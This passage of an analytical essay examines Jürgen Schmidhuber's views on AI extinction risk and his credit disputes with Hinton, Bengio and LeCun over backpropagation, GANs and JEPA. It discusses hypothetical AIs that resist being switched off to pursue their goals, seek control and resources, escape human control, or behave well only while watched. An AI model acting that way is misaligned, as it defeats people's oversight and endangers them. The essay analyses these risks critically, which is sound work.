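He had been blunter six years earlier in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an email interview published on LessWrong. Many members of that forum worry about extinction risk from AI. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "Low for the next few months." He thought it highly probable that within the next few decades an AI of roughly human level would make itself massively superhuman in hours or days, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there".

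He also thought that attempts to make sure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". In his view, somebody would eventually publish working code for a self-improving AI that accepts any utility function. Many users would then give it different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals help their AIs multiply. On the question of which values are good, he wrote that "the survivors will define this in hindsight".

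In the 2025 revision, by contrast, he writes that there won't be many goal conflicts between AIs and people. A few paragraphs later he quotes the passage about survivors again, but starts just after the sentence about conflicts with humans. The conflicts he still describes are between AIs.

The two positions are compatible if the conflicts come early, while people on Earth are giving AIs their goals, and the indifference comes later, after competition has favored the AIs that left. But then people first have to get through a dangerous period, and the AIs' later indifference wouldn't help them do that. Competition wouldn't help either, since it favors traits that make AIs multiply, and sparing humans isn't obviously one of them.

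Part of Schmidhuber's calm comes from his values. He writes in Scientific American that humans won't play a significant role in the spread of intelligence, "but that's OK", because civilization is one step in the universe's path towards higher complexity. He thinks even people who upload their minds to keep up will have to change beyond recognition. Someone who doesn't share his values could accept his whole forecast and still find it alarming.

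A commenter on the 2011 interview pointed out another tension, between Schmidhuber's expectation of very fast self-improvement and his expectation of many competing AIs with none in charge. If one system can go from human level to far beyond it in hours, it may be too far ahead to catch by the time the others get started. Another commenter answered that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. Schmidhuber's later emphasis on robots and factories supports this answer, since rivals could catch up while the leader was still building them.

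### Building on the anthill

Many people who fear extinction from AI already assume that it would be indifferent to humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argues in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) that most final goals would lead a sufficiently capable AI to destroy humanity without malice. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might get rid of people because they could switch it off, and it might use the atoms in their bodies for paperclips. The danger comes from the sub-goals of staying switched on and getting material, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could also adopt.

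The ant comparison can also be used against him, because builders kill the ants under a new house without having anything against them. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny, live almost everywhere and don't need much. Eight billion people need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of climate, so they would probably do worse than ants on a planet that AIs were developing.

In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) said that self-driven AIs will go where most of the physical resources are, which isn't "our little tiny biosphere". When someone asked about losing control of AI, he said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He dismisses the paperclip maximizer as a silly AI that wouldn't stand a chance against its competitors. That may be true, but the AIs that beat it would be better at getting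 resources.

The machines would have to start on Earth, though, and in the 2025 revision Schmidhuber writes that the new machine life will at first be heavily biased towards human-made machinery and infrastructure, because these already exist. It would use the mines, power stations and factories that people depend on. He told The Hindu that the time to be afraid of anybody is when you share goals and have to fight for them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. By that rule, people would have reason to fear early AIs even with entirely different final goals, because both could still need electricity, metal and land.

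Unlike ants, people could also interfere with the machines by trying to switch them off or build a rival AI that would compete for Mercury.

People wouldn't be safe even if every AI left Earth. Schmidhuber expects the machinery near Mercury's orbit to capture more and more of the Sun's light, to run computers and to send energy to colonies further out. With enough machinery between the Sun and Earth, Earth would get waste heat instead of sunlight, and crops can't grow on waste heat. This could happen without any AI landing on Earth or thinking about humans at all.

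The AIs could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The size of space does help Schmidhuber's case here, because AIs that cared about people even slightly could spare them with little sacrifice. But fully indifferent AIs would have no reason to give up even that much light. His argument therefore depends on AIs caring at least a little, and the motive he offers is curiosity, which may last only until they have understood us.

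## His answer to the 2023 warnings and his disputes with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

For years Schmidhuber had made his case mostly to people outside machine learning. In spring 2023 some of the best-known researchers in his own field publicly took the opposite view. In March, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of that month both signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

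Hinton argued that a capable AI would seek more control whatever its final goal, because control helps with almost anything. He also pointed out that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Schmidhuber more or less accepts the second point. He doesn't expect people to control superintelligent AIs for long, but he thinks people will be safe anyway because the AIs will have little interest in harming them.

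### His replies in 2023

He answered the warnings that June on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, saying that some of the people behind the letters "are just seeking attention", since AI dystopias attract more attention than documentaries about AI in healthcare (MLST, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2023). That may be true of some signatories, but it doesn't affect whether their warnings are right.

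It also fits some of them badly. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May statement and then explained that he did not expect AI to cause human extinction. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, argues that most of the risks already exist with current technology and grow as it gets more powerful. Autonomous weapons, for example, already pose most of the risks of robot soldiers. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects less intelligent and less belligerent machines to arrive long before any truly dangerous ones. Schmidhuber could have used this point, because people could learn from the early machines' misbehavior. But the point fails if an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours or days, as he expected in 2011.

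Schmidhuber also said he was "much more worried about 60 year old technology", meaning nuclear weapons, which can wipe out civilization in two hours without any AI. This is a reasonable ranking of the dangers in 2023. But the warnings were mostly about later systems, and the signatories themselves had named nuclear war as a risk.

On a pause, Schmidhuber thought that AI development "cannot be stopped", but that people could steer it in a direction that is good for them. Nuclear weapons are an awkward comparison for this view because, although governments have not got rid of them, treaties and inspections have helped to keep the number of countries that own them down to nine. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Bengio draws the opposite lesson from this history and calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. AI is harder to police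 than uranium because anyone can copy software, but the largest data centers are hard to hide.

Schmidhuber expected the market to channel AI development in a good direction. He saw "a tremendous bias towards good AI", because companies earn money from AI that helps their customers. He was still making this argument in a conversation published a year and a half later, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (Scarfe, 2025). The argument is good for faults that buyers can notice. But customers can't see what an AI would do in a situation that has never come up, and an AI that behaves well only while people are watching sells as well as one that would behave well anyway. The market also does little for people who aren't customers. And Schmidhuber expects AIs to stop being tools and set their own goals. Once they do, customers will no longer choose what the AIs do.

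Schmidhuber does not promise that people will stay in charge. In *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, a 2023 interview for the magazine Nomad, he told Kreye that he had been predicting since the 1970s that an AI smarter than himself could arrive within his lifetime. He said that many colleagues had thought it would take far longer, perhaps millennia, but that many of them had recently changed their minds. In his 2024 talk, he said that the near future will still center on humans, but that in the long run "humans won't be able to follow". He compared the change to the origin of life, when chemistry became biology. He and Hinton therefore agree that people will probably lose their central place, but disagree about how dangerous that is.

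### Cheap AI for everyone

Schmidhuber also expects powerful AI to spread widely instead of staying with a few companies. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he says a data center worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. He predicts that smaller computers with open-source software will soon do what the big centers do now, and that everyone will own "cheap but powerful and transparent AI".

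At that rate, the equipment in the $500 billion center would take 40 years to fall to $5,000. Individuals would wait less than that, because a data center serves millions of people at once and each owner would need only a small share of it. Better software would shorten the wait further. The bigger problem is that large companies can buy the cheaper computers too. In five years $500 billion will buy ten times as much computing, so everyone might own today's AI while a few firms still own the strongest.

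If powerful AI did spread, it would be harder for one company or government to use it to dominate everyone else, which is a real gain. Outside researchers could also study the models, but "transparent" is an exaggeration, because anyone can download a model's billions of parameters and still not know how it will behave.

But misuse becomes more likely. If a million people own an AI that could help cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. The usual reply is that defenders would have the same AI. This is often a good argument in computer security, since an AI that finds a hole in a program can help close it. The argument is weaker for an engineered virus, because people need months to test, make and distribute a vaccine, however quickly an AI designs it.

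The reply also assumes that the attacker is a person. If the danger is an AI with goals of its own, defenders have to rely on other AIs, which may have the same fault if developers trained them the same way. Wide access also means that nobody can recall a model once millions of people have downloaded it.

In 2011, Schmidhuber predicted that many users would give self-improving AIs goals that partly conflict with human goals. Cheaper computers would also make this happen sooner.

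### A decade of arguments about credit

Schmidhuber had fallen out with Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun long before 2023, over who invented what. LeCun led AI research at Facebook for years and now has his own company. In 2015 the three published a survey of deep learning in the journal Nature. Schmidhuber responded with a critique complaining that they cited one another heavily and left out the people who came first. He named Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Ukraine in the 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finn who published the method behind backpropagation in 1970. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error.

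LeCun told The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Schmidhuber objected that LeCun had given no examples. Hinton wrote in 2020 that debating Schmidhuber in public was unwise "because it just encourages him". Hinton added that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation.

Prizes made these disputes worse. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and Jazzyear describes a continuing discussion about why Schmidhuber has never won it. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Schmidhuber called it a Nobel Prize for plagiarism, arguing that Hopfield's network repeated work that Shun-ichi Amari had published in Japan in 1972, and that Hinton had failed to cite Ivakhnenko and Amari. It is fair to ask for those citations, but plagiarism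 is a much more serious charge because it means knowingly taking someone else's work, and scientists often rediscover things independently.

Schmidhuber makes large claims for his own work too. He describes a system he published in the early 1990s, in which one network changes the connections of another, as the first variant of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An ordinary Transformer compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. His system is a "linear" variant, which keeps a running memory and needs only about twice the work. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, points out that Schmidhuber was already writing about learned "spotlights of attention" in 1993. But akmaier also credits the 2017 Transformer paper with combining attention, training methods and a hardware-friendly layout in a way that made the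 idea work on real text. Schmidhuber's system was an early relative of the Transformer, but he did not invent the Transformer itself.

### Are generative adversarial networks a kind of curiosity?

His claim about generative adversarial networks, or GANs, goes back to artificial curiosity. Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 as a way to produce realistic pictures and other data. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture. Another, the discriminator, receives a mix of real and generated pictures and learns to estimate the probability that each is real. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

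Schmidhuber argues that generative adversarial networks are a special case of his 1990 system, in which a controller earned a reward whenever its world model predicted badly.

| Curiosity system of 1990 | GAN |
|---|---|
| Controller | Generator |
| Action | Generated picture |
| Response of the environment | 1 if the picture belongs to the real set, 0 if not |
| World model, which predicts the response | Discriminator |
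| Controller's reward: the model's error | Generator's reward: the discriminator's error |

Suppose the generator makes a picture, so the correct response is 0. If the discriminator predicts 0.9, the generator's reward is the squared error, 0.81. The discriminator then trains on its mistake. Next time it may predict 0.1 for a similar picture, which reduces the generator's reward to 0.01, so the generator has to try something else. Each round lasts a single step, because one picture has no effect on the next.

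Goodfellow and colleagues used logarithms instead of squares. The discriminator D tries to maximize this quantity, and the generator G tries to minimize it:

E[log D(real picture)] + E[log(1 − D(G(random numbers)))]

The second term corresponds to the curiosity game, since it is large when the discriminator correctly predicts 0 for generated pictures. The match is loosest in the first term, which is about real pictures, because the generator doesn't influence them. In the 1990 system, the world model learned from the results of the controller's own actions. A generator that starts with random noise will practically never produce a real photograph by chance. If the discriminator saw only the generator's output, it would learn to answer 0 every time and the generator would learn nothing about photographs, so someone has to supply real pictures from outside.

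The same error also means different things in the two systems. In a GAN, training has succeeded when the generator is perfect and the discriminator's best answer is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The 1990 agent received that same error as a reward, which kept it trapped watching a coin-tossing machine.

The 2014 paper doesn't discuss the curiosity system, but it does compare GANs with predictability minimization, a related method that Schmidhuber developed in 1991. In that method, one network encodes data, another tries to predict each part of the code from the other parts, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a GAN is trained only through the contest between its networks, while Schmidhuber's method adds the contest to some other task. They also said that his method was not a minimax game, in which one side minimizes what the other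 maximizes. Schmidhuber disputes this second claim, and he seems to be right, because his encoder maximizes the error that the predictor minimizes.

In December 2016 he interrupted a tutorial by Goodfellow at the field's main conference to ask about the resemblance. Goodfellow answered that they had already discussed it by email and that he didn't want to spend the audience's time on it. In June 2026, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Schmidhuber again traced GANs to his work of 1990 and 1991.

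Schmidhuber has a good claim to a citation, since the structure of the contest is the same. But his 1990 design did not include the idea of using "is this picture real?" as the question, or show that the result would be a machine for making convincing pictures.

### Who invented JEPA?

The latest dispute is about world models. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent its input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of a missing or future piece of data instead of the data itself. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument* explains the advantage with a small color picture, which contains 150,528 numbers. A robot planning its next move may need ten or twenty of them, so a model that predicts every pixel wastes most of its computation.

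Let x and y be two views of the same thing, such as neighboring parts of a photo. One network, f, computes the embeddings, and another, g, predicts one from the other. Training minimizes the average of

‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

The networks can easily reach zero error without learning anything by producing the same numbers for every input. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs goes into preventing it.

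In March 2026 Schmidhuber published a note arguing that JEPA is "essentially identical" to predictability maximization, or PMAX, which he developed in 1992 with his student Daniel Prelinger. There too, two networks see related inputs, and each tries to produce a representation that matches the other's. For representations y₁ and y₂, training minimizes

ε · Σ‖y₁ − y₂‖² + (1 − ε) · D

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The first term rewards agreement. D is a penalty that grows when different inputs get similar representations, so it prevents collapse. In an account that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, Schmidhuber says that PMAX beat an earlier method on a stereo vision task. He adds that Michal Valko, who led the team behind a similar method of 2020, has praised PMAX and listed many similarities to later work.

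LeCun joked in reply that he had come up with f(x) = 0 in high school and, since every theory is a special case of this, had invented everything. That would be a fair reply to an idea so general that it ruled nothing out, but PMAX had a definite formula, a remedy for collapse and an experiment, so it deserves a better answer.

LeCun replies that JEPA is only a name for a general concept, and that the hard part is preventing collapse and getting good results on large, realistic problems. "Ideas are a dime a dozen," he wrote. DeSegur partly agrees with both men. PMAX had the same basic design as JEPA, and none of the main JEPA papers cites it, but a 2023 JEPA used roughly ten thousand times as much computing, and Schmidhuber's group never turned PMAX into a robot controller. LeCun also says that neither he nor Schmidhuber invented world models, which engineers were using in control theory around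 1960.

Czinner (2026), in *The 90-year-old idea behind JEPA models*, would give the credit to the statistician Harold Hotelling. In 1936 Hotelling showed how to transform two sets of measurements so that they correlate as strongly as possible. If each transformed set consists of k uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1, then

average squared distance = 2k − 2 × (sum of the k correlations)

Making the two representations similar is therefore the same as making them correlate. Hotelling's transformations were linear, and neural networks can learn more complicated ones. Still, Hotelling has a better claim than Schmidhuber if credit belongs to the oldest version of an idea, and LeCun does if it belongs to the version that works at scale. Czinner recommends only adding the missing citations.

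### Different sides on extinction

LeCun and Schmidhuber agree about the risk of extinction. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were "complete B.S." One of his reasons is that today's language models are too limited. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese report on a lecture he gave at a computer vision conference, he thinks language alone will never enable AI to deal with the physical world. Schmidhuber also thinks language models fall well short of an AI that can do physical work.

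But LeCun and Schmidhuber are calm for conflicting reasons. LeCun thinks that engineers will give AIs their objectives and build in guardrails, so that even very intelligent machines will stay under human control. Schmidhuber thinks that the most important AIs will set and pursue their own goals. If Schmidhuber is right, LeCun loses his main reason for calm, while the control LeCun expects would make Schmidhuber's indifference argument unnecessary.

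Schmidhuber is closer to Hinton on control. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton warns that people can no longer simply switch AI off and that it may soon make decisions beyond their control. In August 2025 he suggested building AIs with something like a mother's instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming smarter than them. Schmidhuber hopes that AIs' curiosity about their own origins will lead to a similar result without anyone designing it.

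In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio has sounded more alarmed since then. He told AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, and two months later, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), he worried that society isn't ready for what's coming. Schmidhuber's clearest statement about slowing down still seems to be from June 2023, when he said it can't be done.

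In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Schmidhuber has called his curious agents scientists since the 1990s, but he means nearly the opposite, because his agents choose their own questions and act on the world to answer them.
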